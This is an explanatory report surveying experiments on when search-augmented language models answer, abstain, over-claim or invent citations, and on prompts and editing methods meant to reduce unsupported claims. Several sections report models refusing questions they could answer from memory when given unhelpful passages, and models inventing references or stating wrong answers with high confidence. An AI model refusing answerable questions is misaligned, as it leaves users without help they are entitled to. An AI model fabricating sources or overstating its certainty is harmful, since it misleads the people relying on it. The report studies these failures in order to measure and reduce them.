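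Using the label together with the model's confidence raised the share of right answers by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone, counting only questions the system answered rather than abstained on. Gains were largest on HotPotQA. The label added nothing for Gemma 2 27B on Musique, probably because the model was wrong so often that its confidence already identified most of the errors.

Training a model to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B on Musique questions after replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". With retrieval, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%. This may be because the other four-fifths of the examples still trained it to answer every time.

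### More confidence in wrong answers

Search can also make a model surer of the wrong answers it gives. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured this with the mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP). If a model answered $n$ questions wrongly and stated the confidences $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ in those answers, then

$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n}$$

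The experiment compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one given extra training in using it. The tool was search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. MCIP is measured only on questions that all three versions got wrong, so differences in MCIP between versions can't come from a different mix of questions.

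| | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained | MCIP, no tool | MCIP, prompted | MCIP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search: HotpotQA | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
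| Code: MATH-500 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The trained model was right more often with either search or code, but its confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The model may wrongly treat a page as evidence because it shares words with the question, or treat the search itself as sufficient checking.

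This is plausible, but it wasn't tested separately. The two tools were also used on different subjects, so the difference between trivia and mathematics could explain some of the contrast. On Natural Questions, about two-thirds of the rise came with the extra training, not with search itself. The model was also badly overconfident before it had any tool, with a mean confidence of about 0.87 in its wrong answers. Since the comparison used one very small model, it is weak evidence of how large this effect is in current products.

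Forecasting is a useful check because no page can contain the outcome of a future event. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports that search helped AI forecasters on macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful on politics and on science and technology. Search returns pages in all of these fields, so the lack of negative feedback can't be the whole explanation.

### Training a model to state its doubts

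As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues trained models with a reward that depends on the stated confidence $q$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive constants. If they are equal and the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, when the model states its actual chance of being right. The reward is at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

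An earlier reward gave the same score, 0, to right and wrong answers stated with no confidence. With that reward, the three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. With the new reward, accuracy was 45.5%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.53 to 0.30. Calibration also improved in two other models, with four and seven billion parameters.

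The reward doesn't teach the model to abstain, though. A wrong answer given with zero confidence receives no penalty, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. The model learns to label its guesses, which helps only if the reader sees the labels. A report-writing system would still need a rule for removing low-confidence claims or marking them in the text.

A model that abstains less often can still give fewer wrong answers with high confidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested models without retrieval on 500 multiple-choice medical questions, replacing the right option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option 19.2% of the time and GPT-4o 38.2%, so GPT-5 gave more wrong answers. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 0.8 on 18.6% of questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. The replacement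 option is a little unfair, since a question can contain all the information a doctor needs even when none of the options is right.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models refused to answer more often when given unhelpful passages. The researchers tested open-weight models with about seven billion parameters, LLaMA in English and Qwen in Chinese. They first sampled each model's answers repeatedly without sources to measure how reliably it could give each fact. Then they added ten passages, of which either none or some supported the right answer. They used a search system to find unhelpful passages that resembled the question.

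The overall results for Qwen2.5-7B follow from the published refusal rates and precision:

| | No passages | Ten unhelpful passages | One helpful, nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 11% | 86% |
| Wrong | 57% | 53% | 14% |
| Refused | 3% | 36% | 0% |

With the unhelpful passages, the model gave almost three-quarters fewer right answers and only slightly fewer wrong ones. It refused even questions it could reliably answer from memory. By the break-even condition, search would slightly reduce this model's wrong answers even if every search failed, because it was wrong less often with useless passages than with none.

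Besides refusing too often, the models were more overconfident in the answers they still gave. For LLaMA, a measure of squared error in confidence rose from 0.126 without passages to 0.305 with ten unhelpful ones, and fell to 0.030 when one passage was helpful.

*MuninAI* (2026) describes a similar problem in a research assistant that received five abstracts per question. When the relevant paper wasn't among them, the model treated its absence as a sign that it couldn't answer, whereas with no abstracts it tried to answer from memory and was sometimes right. All three models tested did worse overall with a fixed set of abstracts than with no sources, although the answers they gave were slightly more accurate. A user worried only about over-claiming might accept this, but in one set-up the model ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

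Zhou and colleagues then tried to train Qwen2.5-7B to refuse more appropriately. One common method teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong without sources. After this training, the model refused 68% of the questions it should have answered when given ten unhelpful passages, up from 36%. A second method included unhelpful passages in the training examples and taught the model to give the right answer if it knew it and refuse if it didn't. This raised the share of good responses (right answers and proper refusals) from 29% to 62% when all the passages were unhelpful. But when one passage was helpful, the share fell from 86% to 79% because the model now refused some questions that the passage answered.

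Measuring the model's uncertainty both with and without the passages gave better results. If the model seems able to answer without the passages, the system relies on memory. It may refuse only if neither memory nor the passages seem to help. In the test with ten unhelpful passages, this cut unnecessary refusals for the model with the second kind of training from 46% with a single uncertainty limit to 18%. The method estimates uncertainty from how well repeated answers agree, so the model has to answer every question more than once.

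### Questions that have no answer

In these experiments, the answers missing from the sources existed elsewhere. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, also asked questions that no source can settle. Some concern the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Half of their 1,188 questions were of these kinds, and the rest were similar but answerable.

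Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of proper abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The nine models' individual abstention rates without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%.) Search reduced proper abstention only slightly for most of the models. Much of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point.

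More searching did somewhat more harm. When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit from zero to 19, o4-mini's abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches.

Poor sources didn't necessarily lead to more over-claiming. Xie and colleagues ran six models with four collections of text:

| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
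|---|---|---|
| Current Wikipedia | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% |

With the noisy text, the models abstained about as often as with current Wikipedia, but they used 3.6 times as many resources per correct response because they kept searching. Live web search had the best accuracy and the lowest abstention rate. Xie and colleagues suggest that web results contain so many mixed signals that a model has trouble recognising an unanswerable question. For example, a web page may contain predictions for a future election, and a model can give one of them as its answer.

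#### Pages rarely state that nobody knows

People write mostly about what they know, so documents rarely indicate that a question has no answer. Using another model as a judge, Xie and colleagues found that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign of this. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all of the retrieved evidence indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer.

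These percentages overstate the documents' effect because the questions differ too. For example, a question about tigers' eggs is easy to reject and is also likely to bring up pages explaining that tigers are mammals. To test the documents' effect directly, Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each indicating that the question had no answer. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suspect that the search system often ranked these documents too low or that other pages outnumbered them.

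#### Earlier questions in the conversation

GPT-4o-mini also abstained less on unanswerable questions after a series of answerable ones. Xie and colleagues found this by keeping the final question the same and varying up to eight turns before it. After a series of unanswerable questions, the model's abstention rate stayed level or rose slightly. A user who has had several good answers in a row therefore has reason to be more suspicious of the next one.

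#### Prompts that allow abstention

Changing the prompt worked better than adding documents. The results below are averages for the same six models with current Wikipedia.

| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Prompt that permits abstention | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Prompt with examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% |
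| Model first judges whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Standard prompt, artificial documents added | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The three changes to the prompt raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The gain in abstention was larger than the drop that searching had caused in most of the models. The models still answered more than a third of the questions that had no answer.

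### Facts newer than the sources

The test most similar to the missing treaty year example uses the video game Minecraft. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a search index from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 300 questions about features the wiki documented only after that date, and 700 that the older pages could answer. In one example, a player asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, but not copper.

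Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't mention copper armour. Qwen3 32B stated that the item didn't exist and so provided no points. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B made up a value of eight, when the correct value is four. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's reply as a correct abstention. They treat a denial such as Qwen's as an unsupported claim, because an item missing from an old page may exist by the time the user asks.

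The experiment covered 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. Each answered the same questions with no retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with up to two more searches if the model judged those passages inadequate.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention, unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
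| Accuracy, answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The study by Joren and colleagues lacked this comparison, which gave a result in the opposite direction from theirs. Passages without the answer made models much more likely to abstain from answering. One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The result also holds when denials count as abstentions.

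Further searches then undid part of the benefit and barely improved accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment can't separate the effect of new queries from the effect of more text, but retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered correct abstention.

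The 27 models include recent ones such as Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, but not the largest models of 2026. The result may still apply to those, since neither size nor release date had a significant association with correct abstention, although larger open-weight models answered more questions correctly. On the closed-book benchmark from Artificial Analysis, the leading models differ widely in how often they guess, so an average could hide large differences among them here too.

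### Why the results differ

Arranging the studies by how often models abstained without sources makes the conflict look less puzzling.

| | Abstained without sources | Abstained with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Joren and colleagues) | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Joren and colleagues) | 84.1% | 52% |
| Nine models, unanswerable questions (Xie and colleagues) | 54.7% | 47.7% |
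| GPT-4o (Joren and colleagues) | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| 40 configurations, unanswerable questions (Thakur and colleagues) | 17.1% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unhelpful passages (Zhou and colleagues) | 2.7% | 36.3% |

Models that usually abstained without sources did so less often with them, and models that usually guessed became more cautious. Some of this is inevitable, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had little room to abstain more often. The figures from Joren and colleagues also include questions that the sources did answer. But the pattern would also fit a model that, when given passages, decides whether to answer based on how adequate they look rather than on whether it can answer from memory. Its usual caution or boldness would then affect its answers less than it does without sources.

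Models given the same text differ in how often they abstain. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 26% of questions answerable from its documents, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 also abstained every time the documents contradicted each other, while many other models relied on a single document. Training can make a model abstain more or less often. Thakur and colleagues tested a three-billion-parameter model trained to abstain, which did so on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the training, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

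Instructions explain some of the remaining differences, though their effect varies. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of Wikipedia pages and told it to say so if the pages didn't contain the answer. The model gave a false answer for 54.3% of the batches without a relevant page, and adding up to eight worked examples made no significant difference. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, examples of abstention raised the abstention rate by 13 points. The tasks were quite different, since spotting that a question has no answer is easier than checking dozens of pages for one fact. Thakur and colleagues note that a prompt restricting models to the passages made them decline many answerable questions.

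Whether a model abstains probably depends most on the kind of unhelpful text it retrieves. A passage that lists four kinds of horse armour makes the absence of a fifth easy to notice. A passage about a similar creature, or a page of predictions about a future event, gives the model something to use in place of the missing answer. Several results in *DeclineCraft* fit this explanation. Adding both query rewriting and a second ranking step, which should retrieve passages that match the question more closely, lowered correct abstention in all 12 models tested. Each question came with a short scene about the player, which often led to the retrieval of passages about familiar parts of the game. Removing the scene raised correct abstention in all ten models tested.

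If this is right, a news notice about the fisheries agreement with no date in it might make a model more likely to leave the year out. A page about an earlier agreement between the same two governments, signed in 1987, would be more dangerous because the model might use that year instead.

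## Experiments on instructions to cite or to keep to the sources

When a search returns a page without the answer, the wording of the prompt still affects how the model uses that page. Developers commonly give three instructions: cite a source for every claim, use only the supplied sources, and say so when the sources don't cover the point. For the fisheries agreement, a model told only to cite can still write "in 1987" and cite the news notice, even though the notice gives no year. A model told to use only the notice should leave the year out, and one told to report gaps should add that the notice doesn't give it. Many prompts combine these instructions, so it is hard to tell which one changed the result.

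### Instructions to cite

A model without sources can only cite by recalling references. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, studied how stricter citation requirements change the errors models make. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and used a program to check the references against Crossref and two other catalogues. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, unsupported conceptual claims were more common than invented citations.

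An instruction to cite may therefore change the kind of over-claim without reducing the total. Part of the shift is automatic, because a document with no references can't contain a false one. The sample is small, averaging nine documents per system across all the prompts.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, ran a much larger test, without retrieval. They gave four models 144 questions from six fields and asked for a paragraph with exactly five references. They then varied the prompt in four ways:

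- The references had to come from a set period, typically the last five years up to 2025.
- The model had to write a survey of the literature with eight references.
- The model was not to claim access to memorised training documents.
- All three of these conditions applied at once.

A program looked up each of the 17,443 references in two databases and scored the closest match:

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

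Here $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure agreement in title, authors, year and venue, each from 0 to 1. A reference counts as existing if it scores at least 0.85, as fabricated if it scores below 0.60, and as unresolved otherwise. A reference with the right title and authors, the wrong venue and a year that is off by one scores 0.875, so it counts as existing. This makes the test more lenient than HalluHard's, and it doesn't check whether the paper supports the claim.

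| References that exist | Basic prompt | Set period | Survey | No claims about training documents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The program left 36% to 61% of references unresolved, so the missing references aren't all inventions. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of the unresolved ones by hand and found that 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 were still uncertain. If those proportions hold for Claude Sonnet, it invented about 37% of its references with the basic prompt and about 59% when it had to keep to a set period.

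The models closely followed the instructions on the number and dates of references, which a reader can easily check. When asked for five references, they gave between 4.9 and 5.0 on average, and at most 2.7% of references fell outside the set period.

Adding requirements didn't always make the results worse. Claude Sonnet did better when asked to write a survey with eight references than when asked for five references. A broad survey may let a model choose papers it remembers well, while requiring recent papers rules many of those out. If so, the fabrication rate depends more on how many suitable papers the model can recall than on how strict the instruction is.

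These models are no longer current, but newer ones have the same problem. In HalluHard, two models from late 2025 often gave false or misdescribed references when run without search.

With search, the same models cited mostly real documents. But HalluHard requires citations in every condition, so it can't show whether the instruction to cite makes claims more careful. The experiment on Cohere's Command R+ gives a reason to doubt that it does, since the model often cited a document merely because it contained the right words.

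### Answering "according to" a named source

An older approach names a source in the prompt without retrieving any text from it. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions. They hoped the model would rely on what it had memorised from Wikipedia rather than less reliable training text.

To measure this, they divided each response into overlapping fragments of 25 characters and looked for exact matches in Wikipedia:

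$$\text{QUIP-Score} = \frac{\text{fragments found in Wikipedia}}{\text{all fragments in the response}}$$

For short questions, the model gave an answer and an explanation, and only the explanation counted towards the score. These are some of the results for ChatGPT:

| Phrase added to the question | QUIP-Score, Natural Questions | Right answers, Natural Questions | Right answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
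| None | 32.8 | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6% | 70.1% |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6% | 75.8% |

Instructing models to use only information attributable to Wikipedia increased quotation but hardly changed accuracy. Across several models and datasets, the instruction raised the QUIP-Score, which measures quotation, by 5% to 105% in relative terms. Smaller models in the same families quoted no more with the instruction, or quoted less.

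The phrase in the third row implies that a search has already found a quotation, although the model has no source. Quotation barely increased, and accuracy fell by 5.3 points on Natural Questions and 7.7 on TriviaQA, so a prompt that falsely implies there are sources can be worse than one that mentions none.

Weller and colleagues also checked 200 responses by hand and found hallucinations in 20% of those with the lowest QUIP-Scores and 6% of those with the highest. This difference doesn't establish that the added phrase prevents hallucinations, because models both quote more and are more accurate on popular subjects.

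The score also barely drops when a single detail is wrong. Suppose a model copies a 500-character passage but changes the last digit of a year. Only 25 of the 476 fragments change, so the score is still about 95%. Weller and colleagues warn that text can match Wikipedia without answering the question correctly. With the added phrase, one small model completed Smokey Bear's slogan as "Only you can remember" and went on to explain memory. That explanation used more of Wikipedia's wording than the one the model gave without the phrase.

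*Verifiable by Design* (2024) turned the idea into a training method. The method samples several responses to each prompt, pairs responses of similar length whose QUIP-Scores differ enough, and trains the model to prefer the one that quotes more. Because the reward is still the QUIP-Score, a model can get a nearly perfect score for a quotation with the wrong year.

### Keeping to the supplied sources

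Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a strict instruction on a system small enough to run on a laptop. A search program supplied three passages per question to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model was instructed to answer only from those passages and to reply "Not enough information" if they weren't sufficient, so the prompt combined a restriction with permission to abstain.

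Fasolino compared three conditions, each with 147 runs. In the first, the model received the passages the search program found. In the second, it received three true passages on unrelated subjects. In the third, the closed-book condition, it received no passages and was given a different instruction, which was to answer from its own knowledge. The share of wrong answers below is the remainder after subtracting right answers and abstentions.

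| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model abstained in every run, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. It also failed to answer some questions that it could answer from memory because the search program had missed the relevant text. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it correctly answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory but replied "Not enough information" after retrieval.

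Fasolino emphasises that the model was about six points less accurate with retrieval than without it. But it also gave fewer wrong answers. In numbers of runs, retrieval led to 9 fewer right answers, 9 fewer wrong ones and 18 abstentions. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention none, the totals are:

| Points lost per error | Closed-book | Retrieved passages | Irrelevant passages |
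|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 114 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 3 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| 9 | −93 | −21 | 0 |

The closed-book model and the model with retrieved passages tie when the penalty for an error equals the credit for a right answer. With a larger penalty, retrieval with the strict instruction scores higher. Even the run with 147 refusals scores higher than answering from memory once the penalty exceeds about 5.1 points.

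These figures are a rough guide at best. The runs covered only 37 different questions, mostly about well-known subjects, and Fasolino didn't compare the automatic scoring with human judgement. The difference between the closed-book and retrieval conditions may also come partly from their different instructions. To isolate the effect of the restriction, an experiment would need to supply the same passages with and without it.

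Larger models writing longer answers follow the restriction less completely. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, about 15% of Claude Opus 5's claims were not fully supported anywhere in the guideline sections, even though the model was told to answer only from them.

### Saying when the sources fall short

Allowing a model to report a gap seems to lower accuracy much less when the prompt doesn't also restrict the model to the sources. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, this permission lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points. The model could still use its memory, so one poor search didn't stop it from answering.

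But Gemini 1.5 Pro's many false answers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that permission doesn't ensure that the model detects a gap. Fasolino's irrelevant passages were probably easier to reject because they were about entirely different subjects.

A model without sources can only report gaps in its own knowledge, and it gives fewer right answers when it does. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 5.8 points when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, which gives a rough idea of how many right answers are lost.

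Allowing a model to leave something out may be especially important when asking it for references. Zhao and colleagues asked models for an exact number of references, and the models almost always supplied that many. Asking for "up to five references, or none if you are unsure" might reduce the number of invented references, but the experiment didn't include such a prompt.

### What developers ask of their models

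A user who gives none of these instructions depends on the model's default behaviour. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an earlier update, in August, clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

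An older edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has detailed guidance on uncertainty. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking alone doesn't tell a model when to guess. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points, and the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected scores are then

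$$\text{confident: } 4p - 3, \qquad \text{hedged: } 1.8p - 1, \qquad \text{no answer: } 0$$

The model should decline if the probability that its answer is correct is below about 0.56, hedge up to 0.91 and answer plainly above that. If the penalty for a hedged error were only 0.1 points, hedging would be better than declining once the probability exceeded 0.11. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking, but the second allows far more guesses.

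In that edition's examples, OpenAI wanted models to use round numbers for uncertain quantities. A model could write that "over 100" large animal species died out in the last ice age, but "127 species" was a violation. If a model hadn't memorised a cryptographic code, it was supposed to recommend a tool for computing it. Giving a wrong code was a violation even if the model hedged with "I believe it's…". For the population of Paraguay, the model was supposed to search the web instead of reciting an old census figure from memory.

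These rules were guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and a user's request could override them without mentioning them. A stronger rule against misleading people with intentionally untrue statements required an explicit override.

Anthropic also publishes a document, which it calls a constitution, describing how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Researchers can easily test whether a model follows a rule about round numbers, but testing for a virtue such as honesty requires more interpretation.

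A published aim doesn't show how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well they follow it. A model's behavior can differ greatly from the aim. As Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025, the Spec already ranked expressing uncertainty above giving confident information that might be wrong. Yet o4-mini almost never declined a SimpleQA question, even though most of its answers were wrong.

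Models also name few sources by default. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested four models on Canadian news. Among responses that showed knowledge of a story from the period covered by the model's training data, 92% named no source of any kind. With web access, the models linked to sources but rarely named them in the text.

A model may remember a story without remembering which newspaper reported it. The experiments on references suggest that if the model tried to attribute the story, it would often name a plausible newspaper anyway. Without a search tool, it would be more honest for the model to say that it is answering from memory.

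### Matching the instruction to the sources

The three instructions have quite different effects depending on whether the model has sources:

| | With sources | Without sources | Cost in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite every claim | Mostly real references, but no clear evidence of more careful claims | Many invented references | Not measured separately |
| Use only the sources | Probably fewer wrong answers, especially to short questions | Impossible to follow, though it can increase quotation from memory | About 6 points in Fasolino's test, and all of them when the passages were irrelevant |
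| Report gaps | More abstention, if the model notices the gap | More abstention, if the model recognises what it doesn't know | About 1.5 points with sources, and perhaps 6 without |

When every statement in a report needs a source, the evidence best supports giving the model the sources first, restricting it to them and letting it report gaps in them. Instructing the model to cite helps the reader check the result, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

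For a general question-answering system, the restriction is harder to justify if search often fails. Suppose an error costs three points. In Fasolino's test, the restricted model scored 69 with retrieved passages and 51 from memory. If a share $q$ of searches instead returned only irrelevant text, on which the model always abstained, the restricted system would be better when

$$69(1-q) > 51, \qquad \text{so } q < 0.26$$

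Beyond that point, the right answers it gives up outweigh the errors it avoids. A developer could instead let the model answer from memory when the search fails, as long as it labels the answer as unsourced. Fasolino didn't test such a prompt, so it is unclear how reliably a model would apply the label.

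## Experiments on making claims less specific

When a model can't support a date, it can make a less specific claim that the evidence does support, instead of inventing a citation or refusing to answer. Several recent systems do this for each claim in a finished draft. But removing detail can also make a claim stronger, so telling a model to generalise can either reduce over-claiming or cause it.

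### Less specific is not the same as broader

"In the 1980s" is safer than "in 1987" because it is true whenever "in 1987" is true, and would also be true if the governments had signed in any of nine other years. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, explain this with an idea from philosophical logic. A claim rules out some of the ways the world might be, and a less precise claim rules out fewer of them. If claim $A$ implies claim $B$, then

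$$P(B) \ge P(A)$$

Suppose a model turns "the drug helped these 40 patients" into "the drug works". The new sentence looks less detailed, but it doesn't follow from the old one, and it could be false even if all 40 patients improved. A safer rewrite would be "the drug helped some patients".

Removing a date can make a claim weaker or broader. When a claim reports a single event, such as the signing of an agreement, the date is an extra fact, so the claim is weaker without it. A statistic becomes broader without its date and region, because they define what the number describes. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives an example from finance, in which adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. A summary might report only that adoption rose 12%, as if this were true of all clients everywhere.

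Replacing a word with a more general one can make a claim stronger. For example, if a model changes "cod" to "fish" in "The agreement bans fishing for cod", the new sentence claims a much broader ban. A replacement is safe if the original sentence implies the new one.

### Keep, coarsen or omit

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* describes a method called compositional selective specificity (CSS), which edits a draft without retraining the model that wrote it:

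1. A program splits the draft into atomic claims.
2. For each claim, it proposes one less specific version.
3. A scorer compares both versions with the evidence and gives each a support score from 0 to 1. The scorer combines a language model's judgement with simpler checks of matching words and names.
4. The program keeps the original if its score passes one threshold. Otherwise it uses the less specific version if that passes another threshold, and omits the claim if neither does.

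The following invented example uses the news notice as its only evidence. The thresholds are the method's defaults, 0.78 for original claims and 0.58 for less specific ones.

| Claim in the draft | Score | Less specific version | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governments signed in Geneva. | 0.97 | They signed in Switzerland. | 0.96 | Keep |
| The agreement runs for ten years. | 0.95 | It runs for several years. | 0.96 | Keep |
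| Three rounds of talks in Oslo came first. | 0.30 | Three rounds of talks came first. | 0.94 | Coarsen |
| Officials expect cod catches to fall by a third. | 0.35 | Officials expect cod catches to fall. | 0.93 | Coarsen |
| The governments signed in 1987. | 0.10 | They signed in the 1980s. | 0.15 | Omit |

The notice has no date at all, so it supports the decade no better than the year.

To evaluate the result, the researchers use a score they call overcommitment-aware utility. Let $f$ be the number of supported claims in their original form, $c$ the number of supported claims in less specific form, $u$ the number of unsupported claims of either kind that remain in the text, and $m$ the number of claims in the draft. Then

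$$U = \frac{f + 0.6\,c - u}{m}$$

In the example, the unedited draft has two supported claims and three unsupported ones, so it scores (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2. Deleting the unsupported claims raises the score to 2/5 = 0.4. CSS keeps two claims and makes two others less specific, for a score of (2 + 1.2)/5 = 0.64. If it had wrongly included "in the 1980s", the score would be 0.44, because unsupported claims receive the same penalty whether they are vague or precise.

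The formula gives credit for a vaguer answer, unlike right-or-wrong grading. If "1987" has a 30% chance of being supported and "the 1980s" a 90% chance, giving the year scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, giving the decade scores 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.44, and omitting the date scores zero.

Fixed thresholds don't suit every scorer, so the researchers also calibrate thresholds on held-out claims. For each pair of thresholds, they count the unsupported claims that would remain and calculate a 95% upper confidence limit on the true unsupported rate. They reject the pair if this limit is 10% or more. For example, a pair that leaves 10 unsupported claims out of 200 has a limit of about 8% and passes, while one that leaves 15 has a limit of about 11% and fails. Among the pairs that pass, they choose the one with the highest utility.

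### Results on LongFact

In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 answered all 2,280 prompts in LongFact, and the program extracted 11,705 claims from the answers. The researchers then applied several editing policies to the same answers. "Specificity kept" counts each unchanged claim as 1, each claim made less specific as 0.6, and each omitted claim as 0.

| | Claims left | Supported | Specificity kept | Utility |
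|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Refuse whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| CSS, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| CSS, calibrated | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |
| Perfect choice for every claim | 11,056 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

Calibrated CSS reduced the number of unsupported claims from about 900 to about 150. Refusing whole answers was a poor alternative because it discarded more than a third of all claims, though fewer than one in twelve were unsupported.

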